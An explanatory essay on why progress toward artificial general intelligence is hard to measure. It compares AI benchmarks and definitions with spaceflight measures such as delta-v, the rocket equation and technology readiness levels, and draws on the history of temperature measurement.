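# Judging Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence Without an Agreed Measure

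## What does it mean to say that progress toward AGI is hard to judge?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches humans across the whole range of cognitive tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as its goal, and some governments mention it in their strategies, so people keep asking how close it is. A common answer is that nobody can tell, because AI research has no measures like those that guided spaceflight.

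The claim that progress toward AGI is hard to judge may be right, but as stated it is hard to check because it combines a complaint about the word "AGI", a complaint about tests, and a point about the kind of number a test produces.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples included running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. What mattered to him was whether a system could replace a person in such a job, regardless of whether it was conscious.

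AI researchers arrived at the same words without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg is now at Google DeepMind, and a paper he co-wrote, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), puts the date at 2001. The book described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones they did not know about when they were built. Gubrud's idea was different because he cared about replacing workers, while the book's editors cared a good deal about learning.

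Goertzel liked that the term "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He also saw weak points in the term, writing that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside some abstract mathematics.

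### What people mean by it now

Under a cognitive definition, a system is AGI when it has the mental abilities that people have. Burnell and colleagues use roughly this definition. Economic definitions are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other researchers define AGI by a test score. A group of thirty-three authors proposed a battery of tests based on a psychological theory of human abilities, with a well-educated adult as the standard. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, which makes its performance on familiar ones irrelevant.

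The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against the main families of definition. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the test-score and skill-learning definitions, and it was undecided under the economic one for lack of evidence that AI had replaced labor. One person did all the selecting and scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve little weight now. The disagreement between definitions is harder to dismiss, because they measure different quantities and better data would not make them equivalent.

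The same thing happened in September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its new model Astra. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser consulted several people who have long thought about the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet first. It is hard to think of a test result that would settle this disagreement. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so he counts the early language models as general even though they were barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Bach wants efficient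 learning and better reasoning as well as generality.

Forecasts also depend heavily on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, reports a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later, although a newspaper could easily use the same name for both. Language models drafted most of the review's text and researchers checked it, but the survey figures come from a journal article. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, however. The review also finds that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

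### Benchmarks and what their scores mean

Much of the evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Suppose a benchmark has 500 mathematics problems. A researcher gives the system each problem and tells it how to format the answer, and a program compares the output with an answer key. If 400 match, the score is 80%. For programming tasks, the researcher runs the system's code to see whether it works. For essays, a person or another AI model grades the text against a list of criteria.

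Even this simple procedure involves choices. A system can give different answers to the same problem on different tries, so careful testers repeat the run and average the results. They also have to decide whether the system may use a calculator, search the web or keep notes. The software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test is called the harness, and a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model.

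A score of 80% on those 500 problems may not reflect mathematical ability, because a system that was trained on the problems might score 80% from memory. This is a question of construct validity, which is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine with a given score on a human exam will not necessarily be able to do what a person with a similar score could do. The bar exam is a reasonable test for people because a person who can pass it usually has many other abilities that the examiners don't check, but a machine that passes may not have those abilities.

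A human baseline is the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. How a system compares with humans therefore depends on the group chosen as well as the test. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has fixed which tasks count or how much time and computing a system may use on them. The same system might correctly be judged brilliant at contract law compared with randomly chosen adults and mediocre compared with contract lawyers.

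### What kind of number is a score?

Even if the test is valid and the baseline fair, we still need to know what we can do with the numbers. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), sorts scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing information.

Places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so relabelling first, second and third as 1, 10 and 500 would lose nothing. Celsius is an interval scale. Its steps are equal but its zero is a convention, so any conversion of the form *x′ = ax + b*, with *a* positive, preserves the information, including the conversion to Fahrenheit. A rise of 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise of 10 on either thermometer, but 60 °C is not "twice as hot" as 30 °C, since the same readings in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86. Metres form a ratio scale. Zero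 metres is no length, so only conversions of the form *x′ = ax* preserve the information, and 60 metres is twice 30 metres in any unit.

| Scale | Everyday example | Harmless change to the numbers | What one may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Anything that keeps the order | "A is better than B" |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Also "A made twice the gain that B made" |
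| Ratio | Metres | Multiply by a positive number | Also "A is twice B" |

Saying that something is "halfway there" requires a scale with equal steps and a known start and finish. A ratio scale such as length meets the first requirement, so 50 metres is halfway along a 100-metre track. But a temperature scale works too. Water heated from 20 °C to 100 °C is halfway at 60 °C, and it is still halfway in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 68, 140 and 212. Even a ratio scale, which has a natural starting point at zero, doesn't determine where the finish is.

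Benchmark percentages are ratio numbers when they count solved problems, but they are much weaker as measures of ability. If three successive systems score 50%, 70% and 80%, the first gain is twice the second, so progress seems to have slowed. But if the problems that separate the last two systems are far harder, the smaller gain may be the larger advance, and the percentages alone can't show which advance was larger. Stevens thought that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales", and that they had no need to define zero intelligence. Strictly, they should not even average such scores, since an average assumes equal steps, but he admitted that people who broke this rule often got fruitful results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, his classification of scales was generally accepted,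 but its wider implications were much debated.

### The claim, taken apart

Someone who thinks that nobody can judge the distance to AGI could argue as follows. The engineers of the Apollo programme knew where the Moon was and what their rocket still had to achieve to reach it, whereas AI researchers disagree about what their goal is. Their test scores share no unit, no theory connects any score to general intelligence, and nobody has shown that the tests measure general intelligence at all. So when one expert says that AGI is two years away and another says that it is decades away, neither estimate is based on a measurement of the distance.

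That argument sets several requirements, and a field could meet some and miss others. The field needs an agreed endpoint, definite enough that two observers would give the same verdict on the same system. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar demand, arguing that a definition nobody can assess is of no practical use. The field also needs a scale with a fixed unit, so that a step is the same size near the top as near the bottom, and this year as last year. It needs a theory that links the scale to the endpoint, because otherwise a number can keep rising while what people care about doesn't change.

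Measurement also needs instruments that somebody has checked against the scale. The standard example is a mercury thermometer, which works because mercury expands with heat. A physicist who used one to prove that things expand with heat would seem to be arguing in a circle. The physicist can avoid this by checking it against another thermometer, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer, that works without assuming that things expand with heat.

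The history of temperature suggests that a field can start measuring before it meets all four requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people began with crude ways of ordering things from hot to cold. Early instruments sharpened the concept, and the sharper concept led to better theory and then to better instruments. On this view, the lack of a theory of general intelligence shows that the work is at an early stage and leaves open whether a good measure is possible.

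But general intelligence might be more like poverty or the quality of a PhD program than like temperature. Some philosophers hold that such concepts have too many aspects for one number to capture without losing some of the meaning. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further. She told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that abilities trade off against one another, as in young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, better tests would never yield a single scale, and researchers would do better to report several measures side by side.

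### Three different judgements

A person who asks how AI is progressing may want to know which system is ahead, how fast systems are improving, or how far they are from AGI. In public arguments, people often switch from one of these questions to another.

Ranking one system ahead of another requires a valid test and an ordinal scale. It doesn't require a known endpoint, just as we can see which runner is leading without knowing the length of the race. Ranking becomes difficult when one system is better at programming and the other at law, because the result depends on how much weight each subject gets.

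Measuring the speed of progress usually requires a scale on which equal steps in score represent equal amounts of progress. Measuring gaps in time partly avoids this requirement. If one company's model reaches in June the score that a rival's model reached the previous December, it was six months behind. But anyone who says that progress has *accelerated* is comparing the size of gains at different points on the scale, which requires equal steps, though still no endpoint.

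Distance is the hardest of the three to judge because it requires an endpoint, a unit, some reason to believe that the scale leads to the endpoint, and tests that people can trust. An exact figure for speed does not help, just as a driver who knows her exact speed cannot tell how far she has left to go without knowing where her destination is. Judging whether a system has already arrived is easier, since it requires an endpoint and a valid test for it, but no unit. Progress toward AGI could therefore be hard to judge only in the sense of distance, and a chart of rapidly rising scores would not refute that.

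Researchers have proposed several ways to measure AGI, but these proposals have not settled how to judge progress toward it. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind set out levels running from "No AI" to "Superhuman", but they did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, or how to establish the human level of skill. In 2026 Burnell and colleagues, from the same company, wrote that there was still "no clear framework", and offered a cognitive one as a starting point. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) disputes averaging abilities into one AGI score, because a good average can hide a serious weakness.

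The question is whether any such framework is both agreed on and validated. A committee could settle on a definition without checking the tests, and a carefully validated test could still fail to win agreement. Aguilera Briones expects that more evidence about what AI systems can do will not produce agreement by itself, because the rival definitions rest on different judgements about which achievements matter.

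## How is progress in spaceflight measured?

Spaceflight engineers usually measure progress in delta-v rather than kilometres. Delta-v is the total change of velocity that a spacecraft can produce or a mission requires, and Mars Society of Canada (2021) describes it as the measure of how difficult a manoeuvre is. If a trip requires 12 kilometres per second (km/s) and a rocket design can supply 10, engineers know before anyone builds the rocket that the design is 2 km/s short. When people complain that nobody can tell how far away AGI is, they usually have this kind of measured shortfall in mind.

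### The rocket equation

A car speeds up by pushing against the road. A rocket in space has nothing to push against, so it throws part of its own mass backwards as exhaust and gains as much forward momentum as the exhaust carries away.

Suppose the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s and the rocket throws out 1% of its mass. The rocket speeds up by about 1% of the exhaust velocity, which is 30 metres per second. It is now slightly lighter, so the next 30 metres per second costs 1% of a smaller mass. Equal gains in speed therefore cost equal *fractions* of whatever mass is left. If the rocket burns propellant until half its mass is gone, it gains about 2.1 km/s. To gain another 2.1 km/s it has to halve its mass again, to a quarter of what it started with, and then again to an eighth. Adding up all the tiny gains with calculus gives a natural logarithm:

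*delta-v = exhaust velocity × ln(initial mass / final mass)*

The initial mass includes all the propellant, and the final mass is what remains once the engine has burned it. The Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived the equation in 1897. NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* derives it from the conservation of momentum and then inverts it into the form designers normally use. The designer divides the delta-v that the mission requires by the exhaust velocity and raises *e* to that power. The result is the mass ratio, the required ratio of initial mass to final mass.

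Because of that exponential, every extra kilometre per second of speed multiplies the starting mass by about 1.4 when the exhaust velocity is 3 km/s. Designers can do little to raise the exhaust velocity, since it depends mostly on the propellant. Lecture notes from McGill University give about 3 km/s for kerosene burned with liquid oxygen and a little over 4 km/s for liquid hydrogen.

The equation describes an ideal rocket. Gravity also slows a real rocket while it burns, so for a vertical climb NASA subtracts the acceleration of gravity multiplied by the burn time. A rocket burning straight up for a hundred seconds loses about 1 km/s this way. Rockets tip toward the horizontal as soon as they can to limit this loss, and air resistance causes a further, smaller loss (Shortt, 2017). Engineers estimate both losses and add them to the required delta-v.

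### From the ground to the Moon

Because delta-v adds up, engineers can write a journey as a list of manoeuvres and total it like a household budget.

| Manoeuvre | Delta-v (km/s) |
|---|---|
| Ground to low Earth orbit, including losses | 9.4 |
| Low Earth orbit to a path toward the Moon | 3.1 |
| Braking into low lunar orbit | 0.9 |
| Lunar orbit to the surface | 1.9 |
| Total | 15.3 |

The figures for leaving the Earth come from *The Rocket Equation*, an anonymous online calculator, and those for arriving at the Moon are rounded textbook values. They vary slightly with the route. As a rough check, the table gives 4.0 km/s for the leg from Earth orbit to lunar orbit, and according to McGill's notes, a rocket that can change its speed by 4.5 km/s would only just make that trip.

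The top row shows how the calculation works. A hydrogen-burning rocket with exhaust at 4.4 km/s needs a velocity change of 9.4 km/s to reach low orbit in a single stage. Dividing 9.4 by 4.4 gives 2.14, and *e* to the power 2.14 is about 8.5. The rocket must start about 8.5 times as heavy as it ends, so 88% of its starting mass is propellant, leaving 12% for the tanks, engines and payload. With exhaust at 3.0 km/s, the mass ratio is about 23 and the propellant share is 96%, which leaves just over 4% for everything else.

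One of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Worked Examples* assumes that structure makes up 6% of a stage's mass, not counting payload, and by that standard 4% is not enough. The rocket in the example gives a 12-tonne payload a delta-v of 6 km/s with exhaust at about 3.2 km/s. It has a mass of roughly 122 tonnes, of which 104 are propellant. With the same 6% and exhaust at 3.0 km/s, a rocket could not reach orbit even with no payload. Its final mass would be at least 6% of its starting mass, which limits its mass ratio to about 17 and its delta-v to about 8.4 km/s, 1 km/s less than it needs.

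The hydrogen rocket would reach orbit under the same assumption, but with a smaller margin than calculated. Liquid hydrogen is so light that it needs very large tanks, and engines lose some exhaust velocity in the dense air near the ground. According to the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, a summary of a talk by NASA astronaut Don Pettit, a rocket bound for orbit is 85 to 90 percent propellant and less than 2 percent useful payload.

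Better propellant or lighter tanks would close the gap for the rocket that falls 1 km/s short, but chemistry limits the propellant and the strength of materials limits the tanks. The remaining option is to drop the tanks when they are empty. If a 100-tonne rocket splits the 9.4 km/s equally between two stages, with the same exhaust velocity and the same 6% structure, the lower stage burns 79 tonnes of propellant and drops away with its 5 tonnes of empty structure. The upper stage starts at 16 tonnes, burns most of that, and delivers about 2.5 tonnes to orbit. The two stages' mass ratios of 4.8 still multiply to 23, but the upper engine no longer has to accelerate the lower tanks. Staging also allowed NASA to send the New Horizons probe to Pluto, as Shortt notes, although the probe was tiny compared with the rocket that launched it.

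### A record altitude that was nowhere near orbit

Delta-v works so well partly because it is the right quantity to measure. Spaceflight had other quantities with good units, but some of them would have misled anyone who used them to judge how close engineers were to launching a satellite.

In the late 1940s the US Army was launching captured German V-2 rockets from New Mexico, where the V-2 record was 110 miles (177 km). The Army also had a small American rocket, the WAC Corporal, which had reached 50 miles (80 km) on its own. In a programme named Bumper, the Army put a WAC Corporal on top of a V-2. The fifth Bumper climbed to 244 miles (393 km) on 24 February 1949, according to NASA's *75 Years Ago* and *First Human-Made Object to Enter Space*. According to The Hindu's *The rocket that launched the space age*, the V-2 reached 3,600 miles per hour before the stages separated, and the WAC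 Corporal went on to reach 5,150 miles per hour (about 2.3 km/s).

The flight more than doubled the altitude record, which would have impressed someone plotting such records. Many satellites now orbit lower than 393 km, and Sputnik, the first satellite, came within about 215 km of the ground on each orbit. But the Soviet Union did not launch Sputnik until October 1957, more than eight years after the flight.

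The Bumper climbed to 393 km and came straight back down. A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls, which takes about 7.8 km/s in low orbit. Lifting a kilogram to the Bumper's height takes about 3.6 megajoules, and that was nearly all the energy the rocket had per kilogram, because it had little speed left at the top of its climb. A kilogram in a circular orbit 200 km up has about 32 megajoules, roughly 2 from its height and 30 from its speed. The Bumper therefore flew almost twice as high as that orbit with about a ninth of the energy per kilogram.

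Altitude has a ratio scale with a fixed unit, and the Army could measure it well. It was the right measure for the Bumper's job, which was to carry instruments into the thin upper air. But it had little to do with staying in orbit, and a more accurate reading would not have helped anyone notice this. Engineers could learn it from Newton's mechanics, and those who knew the mechanics had no reason to think the record meant the rocket had almost reached orbit.

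"Reaching space" was also a poor milestone, because which flight did it first depends on where one thinks space begins. The photo page that reports the 393 km calls the Bumper the first human-made object in space. NASA's longer history says that a WAC Corporal became the first American rocket to reach space at 50 miles, and that a V-2 took the first photograph from space at 65 miles in October 1946. Orbit is a clearer milestone because one can tell whether a satellite has come round again without deciding where space begins.

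Distance is also a misleading measure. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, but in the budget above, more than 60% of the delta-v needed to reach its surface is used in the first few hundred kilometres. Semiconductor Engineering reports that about half the fuel for a trip to Mars is used to reach an orbit only 250 miles above Earth. Pettit wrote in Smithsonian Magazine that space is remote because of the energy it takes to get there and back, and that distance has little to do with it.

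### What the equation could not predict

The rocket equation gives the speed a rocket will reach if everything works. It has no terms for money, time or the chance of failure. Of the eight Bumper launches that NASA describes, two met their goals and a third reached about half its intended speed. The other five failed, for reasons including a fuel supply problem, an upper-stage motor that blew up just before separation, and an upper stage that never ignited.

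Knowing the required speed did not help predict schedules either. In February 1949 a simple calculation showed that the Bumper's top speed was about 5.5 km/s below orbital speed, but nobody could tell from this that closing the gap would take until 1957, which depended on budgets, missile programmes and how much governments wanted a satellite. Schedules were still hard to predict after the field matured. In 2010 the US Congress told NASA to have a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, working by the end of 2016. The delta-v needed to reach the Moon did not change, but the rocket first flew in November 2022.

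Cost is only loosely connected to delta-v. A mission that needs more delta-v needs a bigger rocket, and bigger rockets usually cost more. But propellant is a small part of the price of a launch. The price depends much more on how many people it takes to build and prepare the rocket, and on whether the rocket can fly again.

### Readiness levels

Because a promising design may still not work, NASA also rates how thoroughly people have tested a technology. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin drew up a seven-level scale for this in 1974. NASA formally defined the levels only in 1989. A 1995 white paper extended the scale to nine levels, according to the National Academies, which say its purpose is to compare the maturity of different types of technology consistently. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels* explains the current levels roughly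 as follows.

| Level | What people have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Begun to turn scientific findings into applied research |
| 2 | Proposed a practical use, with little or no experimental proof |
| 3 | Studied it on paper and in the laboratory, often with a proof-of-concept model |
| 4 | Tested several components together |
| 5 | Tested a trial assembly more rigorously, in conditions as realistic as they can simulate |
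| 6 | Built a working prototype or representative model |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in space |
| 8 | Tested the technology and qualified it for flight |
| 9 | Flown it on a successful mission |

In Stevens's terms this is an ordinal scale, so the step from a laboratory to space need not be the same size as the step from an idea to a sketch. The levels don't correspond to fixed amounts of time either. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that reduce noise from jet engines, took about seven years to go from basic concept to commercial aircraft, which a NASA manager called "almost meteoric".

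A level also applies only to a particular design. If an engineer proposes a major improvement to a fuel cell that has reached level 9, NASA puts the improved version at level 1, while the old one stays at 9. The level doesn't measure how capable the technology is, so engineers need a measure of capability, such as delta-v, as well as the level. A small rocket that has flown a hundred times is at level 9 but can't reach the Moon, while a Moon rocket that exists only on paper may be at level 2 even if its design has all the delta-v it needs.

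People decide a technology's readiness level by comparing the evidence with the level descriptions, since no instrument can measure it. It is fairly easy to judge whether a prototype has been to space, but harder to judge whether a simulation was realistic enough.

### Readiness levels for AI

Readiness levels are the only one of these spaceflight measures that researchers have applied to AI largely unchanged. In *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020) rated a range of AI technologies on the nine levels. They used the levels because a research breakthrough or a good benchmark score doesn't translate directly into something that works in the real world.

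They ran into a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with rockets. The readiness level of a cleaning robot depends on what it has to do. A disc that vacuums the floor is at level 9, since people have bought such robots for years. A robot that picks things up, cleans underneath, puts them back and copes with pets and children is much further from being sold. The authors therefore rated each technology several times, at increasing levels of generality, where every level includes all the tasks and situations of the level below. They then plotted readiness against generality. Each point shows the highest readiness that any company or research team had reached. The authors judged this from published evidence, and a panel of specialists then reviewed their ratings. Where the evidence was unclear or the reviewers disagreed, the authors drew error bars.

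The charts mostly slope downward. In *AI Watch*, the second edition, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) put virtual assistants that answer set written queries in one domain at level 9. Assistants that take spoken questions on many subjects were at levels 7 to 9, and fully open-ended ones that learn a user's habits were at levels 1 to 3. Rough machine translation was at level 9, while high-quality translation of any text was at level 1. AGI would sit at the far right of such a chart, and the authors say that progress toward truly transformative AI means moving the curve toward the top right corner.

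I think tying readiness to generality is worth keeping in any version of the scale, because "speech recognition is at level 7" means very little until someone specifies whose speech and under what noise conditions.

The shape of the curves is harder to trust. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that a flat curve is more promising than one with a sudden drop, since a drop may mean that a fundamental discovery is still needed. But there is no standard scale of generality, so they chose each technology's levels themselves, usually from its history. They acknowledge that splitting one level into two or three can flatten a curve, and that the lines between the points have no real meaning because both axes are ordinal. Someone could therefore make a technology look closer to general use by dividing the hard part more finely. A delta-v budget doesn't have this problem, because splitting a manoeuvre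 in two leaves the total unchanged.

The ratings also depend on how the rubric describes the levels. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, had a language model rate the same ten graduate theses on robotics and computer vision with two scales. The average was 4.7 with the original readiness scale and 6.2 with the version adapted for AI. One thesis got level 7, a prototype in its working environment, because its algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The test was small, with ten theses and one model, and experts might have given more sensible ratings. But there were no reference ratings to compare the model's with, since no public dataset pairs descriptions of AI systems with levels assigned by experts. Vasquez and colleagues also describe the usual panels of experts as slow, costly and inconsistent with one another.

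Readiness levels don't show how quickly a technology will advance, in AI any more than in jet engines. The second edition notes that large technology companies can take a new technique from a low level to a working product in less than a year. It rated open-ended assistants at 1 to 3. Soon afterwards, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and open-ended conversation, at least, was a mass-market product within months. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had suspected that this level might rise quickly, but they inferred it from the money going into virtual assistants, because the rating itself contains no information about speed.

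## What did spaceflight have that AI research lacks?

In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans compared the pursuit of AGI with the Apollo programme. He started from the experts' disagreement. Some researchers who used to think AGI was decades away were saying it might be close, while others still expected to need an unknown number of breakthroughs. He thought all of them would admit that they didn't know. A survey can average their guesses, but those guesses may all be wrong.

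In his view, they don't know because they have no theory. Nobody has a coherent account of what general intelligence is, or of why people have more of it than dogs. Nobody knows why large language models work as well as they do, or how much better they can get.

The Apollo engineers had theories of gravity and rocket engineering, and they knew how far they had to go. They could model the pressure in a combustion chamber and work out what would happen if they made the rocket 25% bigger. Evans says that Isaac Newton could in principle have used the Saturn rocket's weight, thrust and fuel to calculate whether it would reach the Moon. AI developers keep building bigger models, and the models do seem to be getting close to AGI, but nobody can make an equivalent calculation for them. Evans answers "Maybe, yes!" to whether they will get there, which is consistent with his argument because it gives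 no more reason to expect AGI late than to expect it soon.

He gives the Apollo engineers a little too much credit. Early in its development, the F-1 engine, which powered the Saturn V's first stage, sometimes destroyed itself when its flame became unstable, and no one could work out from combustion theory how to stop this. The engineers tried one injector design after another, setting off small bombs in the running engine to see whether the flame steadied. AI developers now work by much the same trial and error. But the Apollo engineers always knew how much thrust and speed the trip needed, so they could tell whether an engine was adequate.

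### Aircraft, rockets and trees

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) is more pessimistic in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. In surveys, he usually expects human-level AI to take ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert. In his analogy, AI research since 1956 has produced balloons, kites and gliders, and around 2010 deep learning supplied an engine light enough for powered flight. Aircraft changed the world, and he expects AI to do the same. But he places human-level intelligence on the Moon, and a hundred years of improving aircraft wouldn't get anyone there because the trip requires rockets, which work on different principles.

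Brooks adds that we don't know how deep our gravity well is. For a planet of a given density, the pull at the surface grows in proportion to its diameter. He thinks that today's chemical rockets would probably fail to reach orbit from an Earth twice as wide, and that chemical rockets might never manage it from one four times as wide. Doubling the diameter doubles orbital speed, so if the losses double too, reaching low orbit takes 18.8 km/s instead of 9.4. By the rocket equation, a hydrogen rocket that had to start 8.5 times as heavy as it ended would then have to start about 72 times as heavy. On the planet four times as wide, the ratio is over 5,000. An engineer who didn't know the planet's size couldn't tell whether a rocket was nearly good enough or hopeless, however well she understood the rocket.

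Brooks is more confident about which vehicle won't work than this uncertainty justifies. He writes that we "surely know" we won't get to the Moon on winged aircraft. We do know this about real aircraft, because wings need air and there is none on the way. But he offers no comparable fact about deep learning, and he acknowledges that he held the belief before he found the analogy.

It is also hard to tell when AI research has moved to a new kind of vehicle. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, a blog post from late 2024, points out that a new training method, not greater scale alone, enabled OpenAI's o1 model to sustain a long chain of reasoning. Without a theory of intelligence, there is no principled way to decide whether that method was more like a better aircraft engine or the first part of a rocket.

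Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that anyone who accepts this must also count climbing a tree as progress on a trip to the Moon. The climber is indeed a few metres closer, just as the Bumper rocket of 1949 did fly higher than many satellites.

Dreyfus noticed a pattern of early success followed by diminishing returns, and he gave two possible explanations. Researchers might be on a continuum, like a spacecraft that needs more and more energy as it approaches the speed of light. Or they might be facing a discontinuity, where extra effort is useless and only a different technique will work. Either could produce the same disappointing results, so researchers can't tell from a slowdown alone whether to push harder or start again.

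He thought chess pointed to a discontinuity. The program MacHack once considered 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes before making a move, while a human player considers 100 or 200, so people were evidently doing something other than counting out possibilities. He was pessimistic that search could produce a chess master. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching an enormous number of positions. Search was enough for chess, but it was still not a route to general intelligence, because Deep Blue could do nothing else.

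### Distance, mechanism and vehicle

Evans, Brooks and Dreyfus make different complaints. Evans says we don't know how far away AGI is or why current systems work. Brooks agrees that we don't know how far away it is, and adds that we are taking the wrong approach. Dreyfus also objects to the approach, and to people who count any improvement as progress toward AGI.

Any of these complaints could be right while the others are wrong. Greek astronomers had a fair idea of the distance to the Moon about two thousand years before anyone had a vehicle. Even two hundred years ago, as Brooks says, nobody could have argued convincingly for or against chemical rockets reaching it, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the Earth's gravity. Newton could have done Evans's calculation only if somebody had told him the thrust. But brewers made good beer for thousands of years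 without knowing that yeast was alive. Not knowing the mechanism doesn't always prevent success, but it makes it hard to predict when improvement will stop.

The complaint about distance bears most directly on judging progress. Second Thoughts compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, because the boat is fast but the ocean is very wide. The evidence for such a large distance is mostly that there are tasks nobody yet gives to AI. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, the same blog's *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* acknowledged how little is known about the gap: "I dunno what's missing, but something is". That is a reasonable basis for doubting that AGI has arrived, but it gives no estimate of how far away AGI is.

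### General intelligence may not be one place

Spaceflight had a single target, the Moon, and everyone agreed where it was, whereas general intelligence may consist of many abilities, some of which nobody has tested. Second Thoughts imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, until someone notices that it hasn't tried any sport with an opponent, a teammate or physical contact. Its four gold medals gave no information about whether it could react to others, and it turns out that it can only follow preprogrammed plans.

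One reader objected that AI fails at the post's real examples, which included managing a classroom and reminiscing with an old friend, mostly because nobody has given it the cameras, the authority or the old messages. If so, the untested region may contain fewer surprises than the post suggests. A reader of Brooks's essay objected to the Moon analogy, arguing that there may be many useful partial minds between current AI and human-level AI, whereas there is nothing between the Earth and the Moon. Building those partial minds might reveal what a mind is.

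The distance to a goal can be measured even when it has several dimensions. A satellite needs both height and sideways speed, and mechanics makes these comparable by converting both into energy. By that measure, the Bumper rocket was far short of orbit despite the height it reached. Researchers have no comparable rule for how much skill at planning makes up for a poor memory, or whether anything can. A theory of general intelligence would have to supply such a rule or show that there isn't one.

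### Thermometers came before the theory of heat

Evans considers the reply that AI is in an empirical stage and that theory will come later, as Galileo came before Newton. He answers that we can see the rocket going up but still don't know how far away the Moon is. The thermometer is a better example for the reply than Galileo, because people built a good temperature scale, and didn't just collect observations, before they had the theory. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

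Investigators began by looking for fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water. They could check these with a crude thermometer that had no trusted scale, because it only had to return to the same mark every time. Boiling water was less reliable than they had hoped, because its temperature varied with the air pressure and even with the vessel. The temperature of the steam above the water was steadier.

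Then they had to mark the degrees in between. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 in ice and 100 in steam, with equal divisions between, and still give different readings in the middle. When the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. At most one of these liquids can expand evenly with temperature, and finding out which, if any, seems to require a thermometer you already trust.

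In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to judge thermometers without a theory of heat. He reasoned that thermometers of any good type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air inside, so he chose air. This didn't prove that air thermometers were right, since instruments can share an error, but disagreement did rule out the others. A few years later William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and gas thermometers proved to be close to his scale.

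AI researchers could copy much of this. They could write several tests of the same ability, using different questions, and see whether the tests put systems in the same order with the same gaps between them. They could also check whether the average score of a certain group of people stays the same when someone else tests a new sample. If it does, it could serve as a fixed point. None of this needs a theory of intelligence. Nobody could put a piece of the Moon on a test stand, but people can take the same tests as AI systems, so this work would also partly answer Evans.

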